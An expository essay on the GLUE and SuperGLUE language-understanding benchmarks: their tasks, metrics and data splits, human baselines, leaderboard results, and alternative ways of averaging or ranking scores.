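# The GLUE and SuperGLUE Benchmarks as Measures of Language Understanding, and the Use of Their Development Sets for Testing

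## What GLUE and SuperGLUE contain

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its successor SuperGLUE are benchmarks for computer systems that process English. Each is a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers and scoring rules, so that people who build different systems can compare them. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE in 2018 with nine tasks. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with eight harder ones. In both, an online server scores a system's answers to every task, and the mean of the task scores determines the system's place on a public ranking. For years, many researchers treated this mean as a measure of how well a system understands language.

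The server accepts few submissions, so many papers instead report scores on a public portion of the data. Researchers have often used that same portion to choose their model, so these scores may overstate how well the system performs. It is also unclear how far a good score on these tasks, on any portion of the data, shows understanding. Both concerns depend on what a system has to do in each task, how the scoring works, and how many examples there are.

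### Why GLUE reused existing datasets

In 2018 most language systems were built for a single task and tended to fail on text from unfamiliar sources. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward systems that learn something general about English and reuse it. To do this, they included tasks with very different amounts of training data. Two tasks have more than 360,000 examples each, while another has 635. A system that learns every task from scratch will do badly on the small ones, so they expected this approach to be uncompetitive.

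GLUE's nine tasks use existing datasets, chosen because the research field had already accepted them, at least implicitly, as challenging and interesting. This consensus means that researchers cared about the tasks, but it doesn't establish that the nine together cover what a person would mean by understanding a language.

An earlier collection, SentEval, also scored systems on existing datasets. It accepted only systems that turn each sentence separately into a list of numbers, which ruled out methods that compare two sentences word by word. GLUE accepts any system that can take a sentence or a pair of sentences and return an answer. Many of SentEval's tasks were also closely related to sentiment analysis, and a few were nearly solved.

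### Training, development and test sets

Every task in the two benchmarks divides its examples into three parts. SST-2, a GLUE task in which a system decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, illustrates this division. The sizes of its parts are those in the copy that TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, distributes.

A model learns the task from the training set, which here contains 67,349 pieces of review text, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The development set, which many papers call the validation set, is a smaller batch of 872 public labelled examples for choosing between versions of a model. A researcher might use it to decide whether to stop training after two passes through the training data or three. The test set, 1,821 sentences, is only for the final measurement, and the organisers of GLUE and SuperGLUE release their test sets without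 the labels.

Almost all the systems learn these tasks by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained language model on the examples of one task. In a typical case, described in *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) started with BERT, a Google language model trained on a large quantity of unlabelled text. For tasks with sentence pairs, they joined the two sentences with a separator, fed the result to BERT, and put a simple classifier on top of BERT's internal summary of the input. They then trained BERT and the classifier together on the task's training set for at most ten passes, starting from a fresh copy of BERT for each task. A "BERT score" on SuperGLUE is therefore the average score of several separately fine-tuned copies of BERT. The rules don't require a submission to share anything between tasks.

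### Entailment, and how the marking works

Textual entailment, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Given the premise "A woman is playing the violin on stage", the hypothesis "A woman is playing an instrument" follows (entailment), "The stage is empty" cannot be true (contradiction), and "The woman is a professional musician" might or might not be true (neutral). Some datasets keep all three labels, and others merge contradiction and neutral into "not entailment". Four of GLUE's nine tasks take this form, partly because its designers followed earlier researchers who argued that many language problems can be restated as entailment.

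The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. If 20 of 100 sentence pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answers "no" is 80% accurate but finds none of the paraphrases.

F1 deals with this by combining precision and recall. If a model marks 25 of the 100 pairs as paraphrases and is right about 15, its precision is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the real paraphrases that it found, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. The model that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0.

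Matthews correlation uses all four kinds of outcome: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The formula is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

In the same example, the Matthews correlation is (15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75), or 0.58. It ranges from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0.

In one GLUE task, the model gives a number on a scale instead of a label, and the metrics are Pearson and Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how close the model's numbers and the human ratings are to a straight-line relationship. Spearman correlation does the same for their rank order. If people rate three sentence pairs 2, 4 and 5 and the model gives 1, 2 and 3, Spearman is 1 because the order is the same, while Pearson is 0.98. Two SuperGLUE tasks use exact match, which gives credit for a question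 only if the whole answer is right. Results are usually multiplied by 100, so a Matthews correlation of 0.58 appears in the tables as 58, next to accuracies in per cent.

### The nine tasks of GLUE

Two tasks use single sentences. CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, takes its sentences from books and journal articles on linguistic theory, and the system must decide whether each is grammatical English. It should accept "She gave it to him yesterday" and reject "She gave to him it yesterday." The metric is Matthews correlation because the two classes are unequal in size. SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is the film-review task already described, in which a sentence such as "A long two hours with no one to root for" is negative. Its metric is accuracy.

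Three more tasks test whether two sentences mean the same thing. The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) contains sentence pairs that a program extracted from online news and people then judged. For example, "Shares in the airline fell 4 percent on Tuesday" and "The airline's stock lost 4 percent Tuesday" are paraphrases. Paraphrases make up 68% of the pairs, and GLUE reports both accuracy and F1.

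QQP, Quora Question Pairs, has the same format but uses questions from the website Quora. "How can I learn to swim as an adult?" matches "What is the best way for an adult to learn swimming?" but not "How long does it take an adult to learn to swim?" In QQP, 63% of pairs do not match, and the metrics are also accuracy and F1. Wang and colleagues noticed that the mix of labels in the test set differs from the mix in the training set.

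STS-B, the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, is the task that uses a rating scale. The system predicts how similar people rated two sentences, which are drawn from news headlines, image and video captions, and entailment data. "A man is slicing an onion" and "A man is cutting a vegetable" might be rated between 3 and 4 out of 5. The GLUE paper gives the bottom of the scale as 1, but the description distributed with the data gives it as 0. The metrics are Pearson and Spearman correlation.

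The remaining four are entailment tasks. The largest is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Its premises come from ten sources, including transcribed speech, fiction and government reports, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and labeled the pairs. A premise might be "yeah, we moved out there when the kids were small", which contradicts the hypothesis "The speaker has never had children". The metric is accuracy, measured separately on a matched portion, with the same kinds of text as the training set, and a mismatched portion, with other kinds.

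QNLI is adapted from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which pairs each question with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. The GLUE team paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph, and the system must decide whether the sentence contains the answer. For example, "The first boats passed through in 1825" answers the question "When did the canal open?", while "Work on the canal began in 1817" does not, though it shares more words with the question. To favor such cases, the team dropped pairs with little word overlap, then kept every case in which the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer. They balanced these with an equal number in which the most similar sentence did contain the answer but another sentence was a close second. The team replaced an early release of QNLI because a flaw let systems solve an easier task than the intended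 one. The metric is accuracy.

RTE, Recognizing Textual Entailment, combines data from four annual competitions, with text from news and Wikipedia. For example, "The firm, which Ana Duarte founded in Porto, sold its last factory on Monday" entails that Ana Duarte started a company, but not that the firm has closed. Each example is labeled entailment or not entailment, and the metric is accuracy.

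WNLI restates the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences that experts wrote to defeat simple statistical methods. Each has a pronoun whose meaning depends on a single word or phrase. In "Nadia lent Ruth an umbrella because she had a spare one", "she" is Nadia, but if the sentence ends with "because she had forgotten hers", "she" is Ruth. The GLUE team replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked whether the original sentence entails the result, so "Ruth had a spare one" is not entailed. The test examples are new ones from fiction books, and 65% of them have the answer "not entailment", whereas the training set is balanced. Some sentences in the development set also occur in the training set with the opposite label, so memorising the training set can lower a model's score. The metric is accuracy.

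For CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI the organisers held test labels that had never been public in any form.

### How the SuperGLUE team chose its tasks

Within about a year, the best systems had passed an estimate of non-expert human performance on GLUE, so much the same team built SuperGLUE as a harder benchmark. Wang and colleagues required each task to test understanding of English texts and to be beyond the systems of the time, but solvable by most college-educated English speakers without specialist knowledge. Each task needed an automatic metric that agreed with human judgment of the answers, which ruled out some text-generation tasks. It also needed existing public training data under a licence that allowed redistribution. The team preferred simple formats because a complicated one would push people to engineer a special model for a single task.

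The SuperGLUE team then put out an open call to researchers for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They rejected many immediately because of licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They tested each of the rest with a BERT-based model and with people, mostly crowd workers, and dropped tasks that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for BERT.

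The SuperGLUE team rejected tasks on which BERT came too close to human accuracy or exceeded it. On PAWS-Wiki, a paraphrase task, BERT reached 91.9% accuracy and the crowd workers 84%. On a task that involved judging whether a search query is a well-formed question, BERT scored 82.3% against a human estimate of 88.4%, a six-point gap that the team considered too small. SuperGLUE kept RTE and the Winograd sentences, the two hardest GLUE tasks.

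SuperGLUE included only tasks on which BERT, in early 2019, did worse than people given brief instructions. The gap between people and machines at launch is therefore not independent evidence that machines lacked understanding in general. The team acknowledged that its human scores depended on how clear the instructions were and how much effort the workers made. A task like PAWS-Wiki may have been dropped as much because of unclear instructions or low effort as because BERT did well on it.

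### The eight tasks of SuperGLUE

GLUE had only single sentences and sentence pairs. SuperGLUE adds whole paragraphs, multiple-choice answers and pronouns marked in their context.

BoolQ is a yes/no question-answering task. The questions are real, anonymized Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. For example, a passage on the botany of fruit might come with the question "is a tomato a berry", to which the answer is yes. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, stress that people asked these questions unprompted, and found that answering them often requires an inference much like entailment rather than looking up a fact. The metric is accuracy, and always giving the more common answer scores 62%.

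CB, the CommitmentBank, tests whether a model can tell if a writer is committed to the truth of a clause inside a longer sentence. For example, someone who writes "The mayor doesn't know that the bridge has reopened" is committed to the bridge having reopened, but someone who writes "Do you think the bridge has reopened?" is not. The texts come from the Wall Street Journal, British fiction and transcribed conversations, and SuperGLUE keeps only items on which the annotators largely agreed. The task is three-way entailment, with the clause as the hypothesis. Neutral items are scarce, so the metrics are accuracy and the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the three labels.

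In COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), the system picks the more likely of two causes or effects of an event. For example, if the milk went sour, the system must choose whether somebody left it on the counter overnight or poured it into a glass. The dataset's creators wrote every item by hand, on topics from blogs and an encyclopedia of photography. The metric is accuracy.

MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension) gives a paragraph, a question and a list of possible answers, any number of which may be right. For example, Lena might have locked herself out in a paragraph where her brother keeps her spare key and lives across the road. For the question "Where can Lena get a key?", "from her brother" and "across the road" are then both true, and "at her office" is false. In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) collected the questions in four steps,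 using paragraphs from seven kinds of source that include news, fiction, school science books and reports on the 9/11 attacks. Five crowd workers read each paragraph and wrote questions that took more than one sentence to answer. Other workers then saw each question with one relevant sentence at a time, and the researchers dropped any question that a majority could answer from a single sentence. Three workers wrote right and wrong answers, and three more checked the result.

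SuperGLUE scores MultiRC in two ways. One is F1 over all the answer options in the dataset, with each treated as a separate true/false item. The other is exact match, which counts a question as correct only if the system judges every one of its options correctly. The two measures differ greatly because a question has more than five options on average.

ReCoRD (Reading Comprehension with Commonsense Reasoning Dataset) uses news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The system sees an article and a further sentence with a name missing, and fills the gap with one of the names in the article. For example, the sentence might be "The strike has closed the port of ___ since Friday", with Marseille, Lyon and France as the choices. If the article refers to the right entity in several ways, all of them count as correct. The metrics are exact match and an F1 over words, which would give "Port Vell"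 partial credit if the correct answer were "Port Vell Marina". The scorer compares each answer with the accepted form that fits it best.

RTE is the same task with the same data as in GLUE.

In WiC (Word-in-Context), a system must decide whether a word has the same sense in two short texts. For example, "bank" has different senses in "The bank refused the loan" and "They picnicked on the bank". The texts come from Wiktionary and from WordNet and VerbNet, which are databases of English vocabulary. The metric is accuracy.

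WSC uses the Winograd sentences directly, without converting them to entailment. Each item marks a pronoun and a noun, such as "she" and "Ruth" in the umbrella sentence, and the system decides whether they refer to the same thing. The metric is accuracy. No sentence appears in more than one portion of the data, which avoids the problem in WNLI. However, according to the description that TensorFlow distributes with the dataset, the development items are true Winograd sentences, in which changing one word changes the answer, while the test items come from fiction and are more straightforward, with many nouns to choose among and little ambiguity. The development score therefore measures performance on a different kind of sentence from the test score, even if nobody has used the development set to choose anything.

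### How many examples each task has

The table gives the number of examples in the released files.

| Task | Training | Development | Test | Metrics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| **GLUE** | | | | |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | accuracy |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | accuracy, F1 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 | accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | Pearson, Spearman |
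| MNLI, matched | 392,702 | 9,815 | 9,796 | accuracy |
| MNLI, mismatched | (same) | 9,832 | 9,847 | accuracy |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | accuracy |
| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | 635 | 71 | 146 | accuracy |
| **SuperGLUE** | | | | |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 3,270 | 3,245 | accuracy |
| CB | 250 | 56 | 250 | accuracy, mean F1 |
| COPA | 400 | 100 | 500 | accuracy |
| MultiRC (questions) | 5,100 | 953 | 1,800 | F1 over options, exact match |
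| MultiRC (answer options) | 27,243 | 4,848 | 9,693 | |
| ReCoRD | 100,730 | 10,000 | 10,000 | F1 over words, exact match |
| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WiC | 5,428 | 638 | 1,400 | accuracy |
| WSC | 554 | 104 | 146 | accuracy |

Several of these figures differ from the table in SuperGLUE's own paper. That table gives 300 test examples for RTE, which must be a slip for 3,000. RTE uses the same data as in GLUE, according to the paper, and GLUE's test set has about 3,000 examples. The TensorFlow and Hugging Face dataset catalogs also list 3,000 for SuperGLUE's copy. The table gives 57 development examples for CB, but the released files have 56, and the paper's development accuracies for CB, 94.6% and 96.4%, match 53 and 54 right answers out of 56. The table also rounds the WiC training set up to 6,000. Its caption describes the MultiRC counts as answers, but they must be questions,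 because the files contain a little over five answer options for each one counted, close to the 5.4 options per question that Khashabi and colleagues report. The MultiRC test set combines two batches of evaluation data that the creators released a year apart, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *MultiRC* project page.

The development sets vary widely in size, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on CB, 1.4 on WNLI, 1.0 on COPA and WSC, and 0.4 on RTE, but by less than 0.003 on QQP. The overall score weights every task equally, so CB's 56 development examples count for as much as ReCoRD's 10,000.

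### The diagnostic sets

Besides its tasks, GLUE has 1,100 labelled entailment examples (1,104 in the released file) that language experts built by hand to show where a system goes wrong. They do not count toward the overall score. Each example has tags for the linguistic phenomena it involves, grouped under four broad headings.

Lexical semantics (368 examples) covers the meaning of words. For example, "The soup was inedible" contradicts "The soup was edible". Predicate-argument structure (424) covers who did what to whom, so "The wind opened the door" entails "The door opened" but not "The wind opened". Logic (364) covers negation, quantities, conditionals and the like. "Nobody on the team owns a dog" entails "Nobody on the team owns a poodle", but not the reverse. Knowledge (284) covers inferences that need facts or common sense from outside the text, as when "The climbers reached the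 top of Everest" entails "The climbers reached a summit in Asia". Some examples are tagged with more than one category.

To make an example, Wang and colleagues picked a phenomenon, found a real sentence that could show it in a news article, Reddit post, Wikipedia page or academic paper, and edited that sentence into a pair with as few changes as possible. They labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise. In the dog and poodle example, the label is entailment in one direction and neutral in the other, although the words are the same, so a system that only counts shared words cannot get both right. Of the labels, 42% are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction.

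The team also checked whether a classifier could predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They trained two simple classifiers on only the hypotheses from large entailment datasets. On the diagnostic examples, these got 32.7% and 36.4% right, about chance level for three labels.

The diagnostic set has no training data. In GLUE, each system answers it with its model trained on MNLI, and the metric is a three-label version of Matthews correlation. The authors warn against comparing scores across categories, because they chose the examples by hand and there is no standard for how hard each category should be. Comparing two systems on the same category is fair. SuperGLUE keeps the set but does not include MNLI, so it merges neutral and contradiction into "not entailment" and uses each system's RTE model.

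SuperGLUE's second diagnostic, Winogender, tests for gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns. It has 356 entailment examples, in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. One pair might contain "The electrician phoned the tenant because she had found a fault" and the same sentence with "he", both with the hypothesis "The electrician had found a fault". The metrics are accuracy and the gender parity score, which is the percentage of pairs on which a system gives the same answer to both versions. A system that gives the same answer to every example has perfect parity, so a high parity score is meaningful only alongside good accuracy. Wang and colleagues add that a poor parity score is clear evidence of bias but a good one does not rule it out, and that the examples include neither gender-neutral "they" nor non-binary pronouns.

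## How the single score is computed, and how people and models have scored

GLUE and SuperGLUE compute a system's overall score in the same way. If a task has two metrics, the scorer averages them into one task score. It then averages the task scores, so every task counts equally whatever its size. Wang and colleagues call the result a macro-average.

The best baseline in the GLUE paper is an example of this calculation. It was a neural network of a kind common before BERT, which Wang and colleagues trained on all nine tasks together, using word representations from ELMo, an earlier pretrained model. Its test results, multiplied by 100, were as follows.

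| Task | Results | Task score |
|---|---:|---:|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | 78.0, 84.4 | 81.2 |
| QQP | 84.3, 63.1 | 73.7 |
| STS-B | 74.2, 72.3 | 73.25 |
| MNLI | 74.1, 74.5 | 74.3 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **Mean** | | **70.0** |

The nine task scores add up to 630.25, so their average is 70.0. Averaging the thirteen raw results instead would give 71.7, because the four tasks with two metrics would each count twice.

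No baseline did better on WNLI than always answering "not entailment", so Wang and colleagues entered that answer for every system. The resulting score contributes 7.2 of the 70.0 points.

The task scores are also not on the same scale. A system that has learned nothing scores 0 on CoLA, which uses Matthews correlation, but about 50 on RTE and 65 on WNLI. Two of the 2018 baselines scored exactly 0.0 on CoLA. On SuperGLUE, according to Wang and colleagues, always giving the most common answer scores 47.1 overall. BERT's 69.0 was therefore less than halfway from that score to a perfect 100.

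### What equal weighting does

GLUE's test sets contain about 425,000 examples, and 92% of them belong to QQP, so an average over examples would mostly measure performance on that one task. Weighting the tasks equally prevents this, but it gives each example in a small task a lot of influence on the overall score.

One more right answer on WNLI, which has 146 test items, raises its accuracy by 0.68 points and the overall score by 0.076. One more right answer on QQP, which has 390,965, raises its accuracy by 0.00026 points. If accuracy were QQP's only metric, the overall score would rise by about 0.00003, roughly 2,700 times less than for WNLI. (F1 is the other half of the QQP score, and its change is of the same order.)

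By mid-2019, developers had raised WNLI accuracy from 65.1 to 90.4 by using rules of thumb to generate extra training examples. The gain comes from 37 more correct answers and adds 2.8 points to the GLUE score.

Early progress on GLUE also came disproportionately from small tasks. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) lists the results of BigBird, a BERT variant trained on several tasks at once, which held the record in May 2019 with a score of 83.9, 13.9 points above the 2018 baseline. By my arithmetic from the two sets of results, CoLA contributed 3.5 points and RTE 2.9, together almost half the gain, though the two tasks have only about 4,000 test examples combined. QQP contributed 0.8. WNLI contributed nothing, because BigBird scored 65.1 on it, the same as the baseline.

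BERT's developers left WNLI out of their published average, calling the dataset problematic. The larger BERT model averaged 82.1 by their method, while its official GLUE score was 80.5. The 82.1 also counts the two portions of MNLI as separate tasks and uses a single metric for tasks where the official score averages two. Nangia and Bowman disagreed that WNLI was broken, since the people they tested got 95.9% of it right. They thought the dataset showed a real weakness of neural networks when training examples are few and there are no simple cues.

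When they built SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues kept the equal weights. Their reason was modest: they had no fair criterion for choosing any others.

### How people scored on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on GLUE by hiring crowd workers through an online platform. For each task, a worker read short instructions and answered 20 random examples from the development set, five to a page, with a button that revealed the right answers. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. They set this threshold low because the platform could not fully prevent workers from changing their answers after seeing the labels.

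The researchers then drew 500 random examples from each test set, or 145 for WNLI. Five workers answered each example, and the researchers took the majority answer, or the average rating for STS-B. The GLUE server scores only complete test sets, so the researchers sent the answers privately to the organisers.

The people scored 87.1, against 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for BigBird. They did better than both models on six of the nine tasks and worse on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. They trailed furthest on QQP, with an F1 of 59.5 against BERT's 72.1. BERT had learned from about 364,000 labelled question pairs, while the people had 20 examples and a set of instructions. Nangia and Bowman found those instructions hard to write because they could not infer a simple rule that matched the labels.

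The paper calls its figure conservative, meaning that better-prepared people would probably score higher. The CoLA results are good evidence for this. The majority answer of five expert annotators had a Matthews correlation of 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowd workers.

Nangia and Bowman also looked at the examples on which all five workers agreed. On these, people scored 93.7 and BERT scored 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. I find this comparison less persuasive, because choosing examples by human agreement removes many of those that people get wrong, which favours people whatever the reason for their mistakes. Nangia and Bowman use the result more narrowly, to support their view that vague instructions had hurt the workers on MRPC and QQP. On the agreed examples, the human deficit on MRPC became a small lead and the deficit on QQP shrank.

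They also retrained BERT on less data, to make its training more like the workers'. Its score fell to 75.8 with at most 5,000 training examples per task, 70.7 with 1,000 and 68.5 with 500. On MRPC and QQP, it fell below the human score with 1,000 examples or fewer. So in 2019 people needed far fewer examples than BERT to learn a new task, even where BERT scored higher with the full training data.

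The human baseline is the score of a panel. If five people each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. The real gain from voting is smaller because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard examples. Still, a typical worker alone would probably have scored below the baseline of 87.1.

### How people scored on SuperGLUE

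SuperGLUE used a similar method for four of its eight tasks (BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC). Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled up to 30 development examples and checked each answer against the true label. Only those who completed at least five examples and did at least as well as the median worker could continue, a stricter filter than GLUE's. Five workers then labelled each of 100 random test examples per task, or the whole test set for WSC, and the majority answer counted.

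The team took its other four estimates from earlier papers. The figures for WiC, MultiRC and ReCoRD came from the datasets' creators, and the figure for RTE came from Nangia and Bowman. The average over all eight tasks was 89.8.

A sample of 100 gives a rough estimate. If people would answer 90% of the full test set correctly, the standard error of a score on 100 random items is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs about 6 points either way. On COPA the panel got all 100 right, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The RTE estimate is more precise because the sample was 500. The score of 93.6 has a standard error of 1.1 points.

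These errors shrink in the overall average because each task is only an eighth of it. But the BoolQ estimate's standard error of 3.1 points alone adds an uncertainty of about 0.4 points to the human baseline of 89.8, and the first models to pass that baseline did so by only about half a point.

### The leaderboard record

When GLUE was released in 2018, its best baseline scored 70.0. GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, reached 72.8, and BERT then reached about 80 (Nangia and Bowman give 80.5, Wang and colleagues 80.2). On 24 May 2019 the highest score was BigBird's 83.9. By early July, about six weeks after the human estimate was published, the highest score was 88.4. That was 1.3 points above the human estimate, and the leading system outscored people on four of the tasks.

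The WNLI jump was a considerable part of this. If BigBird had improved only on WNLI, to 90.4, its overall score would have been 86.7, within half a point of the human estimate.

SuperGLUE appeared the same year and left models much more room to improve. BERT scored 69.0 on it. A version of BERT first trained on related datasets, such as MNLI for the entailment tasks, scored 71.5, which was 18 points below the human baseline.

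The gap closed in under two years. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that, as of early January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena had become the first systems to pass the human baseline. Gilbane, which carried Microsoft's announcement, gives DeBERTa's score as 90.3 on SuperGLUE and 90.8 on GLUE. DeBERTa's SuperGLUE entry was an ensemble that combined the predictions of several models, much as the human baseline combined the answers of five workers.

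Later gains were small. *Vote'n'Rank*, a 2022 paper on ranking methods, gives a snapshot in which ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, scores 90.6 on SuperGLUE and the GLUE record is 91.2. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists two later SuperGLUE records from 2022: ST-MoE at 91.2 and Vega v2, in October, at 91.3. Its chart starts with BERT's GLUE score of 80.5 and places it beside the human baseline for SuperGLUE, which makes BERT look closer to people than it was. On SuperGLUE, BERT scored more than 20 points below people.

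### What "above the human baseline" means

DeBERTa's lead over people looks quite different on individual tasks. The human and DeBERTa figures below come from a May 2021 copy of the SuperGLUE leaderboard in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021). The BERT figures are from the SuperGLUE paper.

| Task | BERT | People | DeBERTa | DeBERTa minus people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
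| BoolQ | 77.4 | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB | 79.65 | 97.35 | 96.65 | −0.7 |
| COPA | 70.6 | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | 47.0 | 66.85 | 75.95 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 71.65 | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 71.6 | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| WSC | 64.3 | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| **Mean** | **69.0** | **89.8** | **90.3** | **+0.5** |

People beat DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's overall lead came from MultiRC, where it was 9.1 points ahead, and without that task people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3. The MultiRC estimate for people is one of those the SuperGLUE team borrowed, and it covers only part of the SuperGLUE test set. It is low partly because exact match is strict. People scored 81.8 on F1 but 51.9 on exact match.

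In January 2021, DeBERTa's average over eight tasks passed that of a panel of briefly trained crowd workers by an amount similar to the uncertainty in the panel's score. The 18-point gap of 2019 had gone, which is too large a change for sampling error to plausibly explain. But the result doesn't show that DeBERTa was better than people on most of the tasks, or better than experts on any of them.

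Many of the labels are the majority answer of several annotators, who on some examples disagree for good reason. A model trained on thousands of labels can learn which answer most annotators would give. Bowman (2020), one of the benchmarks' creators, thought that models were probably better at this than people were, and asked in the talk *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* whether this made them look better than they are. The QQP result fits that suspicion, since BERT's advantage there came from having learned how the labellers behaved.

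Before DeBERTa's entry, Bowman also reported that T5, Google's strongest entry at that time, scored about 10 points below people on SuperGLUE's diagnostic set of entailment examples. The gap remained in the 2021 snapshot, where DeBERTa scored 66.7 and people scored 76.6. The diagnostic set does not count toward the overall score, so a system could pass the overall human baseline while still doing much worse than people on this set.

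### Other ways to combine the scores

Shavrina and Malykh argue that the plain mean is the wrong way to summarise such results, and prefer the geometric or harmonic mean. The geometric mean of *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product. The harmonic mean, used in F1, is *n* divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both give more weight to low scores, so one very weak task lowers the result more than it would under the plain mean. The 2018 GLUE baseline has a plain mean of 70.0, a geometric mean of 67.8 and a harmonic mean of 64.9, and its score of 33.6 on CoLA accounts for most of the difference.

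A paper that recalculated the leaderboards as of May 2021 found people in first place on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, up from sixteenth on GLUE. It concluded that models had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

I don't think the choice of mean explains these results. For SuperGLUE, Shavrina and Malykh counted the two diagnostic sets as tasks, and people did much better than the models on both. With those sets included, people lead even on the plain mean, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa leads on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1.

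The GLUE result has a more serious problem. The paper's human geometric mean, 86.9, matches the mean of the nine tasks with the two portions of MNLI counted separately. DeBERTa's results on the same columns give a geometric mean of about 90.5, but the paper lists 86.25. It would explain the difference if the models' means included the GLUE diagnostic set, on which they did badly, while the human mean left it out because Nangia and Bowman had not measured human performance on it.

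The geometric mean also can't handle zeros or negative values sensibly, a practical problem that Shavrina and Malykh mention in part. The two 2018 baselines that scored 0.0 on CoLA would have a geometric mean of 0 whatever they scored on the other eight tasks.

Another proposal is to combine rankings instead of averaging scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) treats each task as a voter that ranks the systems from best to worst, and combines these rankings using rules from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. The main attraction is that this avoids adding accuracies to correlations.

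They tried several rules. Plurality counts the tasks on which a system ranks first. The Borda count gives a system one point for every system below it on each task. The Dowdall rule gives a full point for first place, half for second, a third for third and so on. The Copeland rule compares systems in pairs. The system ahead on more tasks wins the pair, and a system's score is its wins minus its losses.

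Some of these rules change the order of the SuperGLUE leaderboard. In the snapshot of 22 entries that Rofin and colleagues used, people ranked fourth by the plain mean but first by plurality, Dowdall and Copeland. Their Copeland score was 20, meaning they won 20 of their 21 pairwise comparisons and tied the other. The earlier comparison with DeBERTa shows why the rankings differ. In a mean, DeBERTa's 9.1-point lead on MultiRC outweighs its five small deficits. In a Copeland comparison, MultiRC counts as one task out of eight, and people win five to three.

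People rank fourth under the Borda count. If only people, DeBERTa and T5 + Meena were ranked, people would come first with 10 points, ahead of DeBERTa with 7.5 and T5 + Meena with 6.5. But in 2021 even quite weak models scored higher than people on MultiRC, and people lose a point for each such model on the list.

Under a voting rule, the order of two systems can depend on which others have entered. Rofin and colleagues measured how often this happens by starting with two random systems and adding the rest one at a time. On GLUE, a new entry disturbed the ranking about 8 times per run with Borda, 9 with Dowdall and 3 with Copeland, but never with the mean. Plurality also left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with another system, because few of them were best on any task. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting method can have all the properties one would want, so a cleverer rule could not fully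 remove this problem.

Voting rules also ignore the size of a difference. People beat DeBERTa on five tasks, but two of the margins, 0.4 points on RTE and 0.7 on CB, are smaller than the likely sampling error in the human score. Voting rules count both as full wins. Rofin and colleagues' finding that people still lead on SuperGLUE is therefore no firmer than the finding that models do.

It is less clear how much the choice of method affects the ranking of models. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) start from the Kemeny consensus, the order that disagrees with the task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. Computing it exactly becomes impractical with many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count. When they compared the Borda order of 105 GLUE systems with the order given by the plain mean, the top four were the same, the fifth and sixth swapped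 places, and three others in the top ten moved by one to three places.

The overall agreement was high, with a Kendall correlation of 0.92 on GLUE and 0.91 on SuperGLUE, where 1 means two rankings are identical. Rofin and colleagues give much lower correlations for Borda, 0.41 and 0.24. Their leaderboards had fewer entries, but 0.24 is hard to reconcile with their own finding that Borda and the mean agree on the first six SuperGLUE places and on which seven systems come last. I trust the higher figures more.

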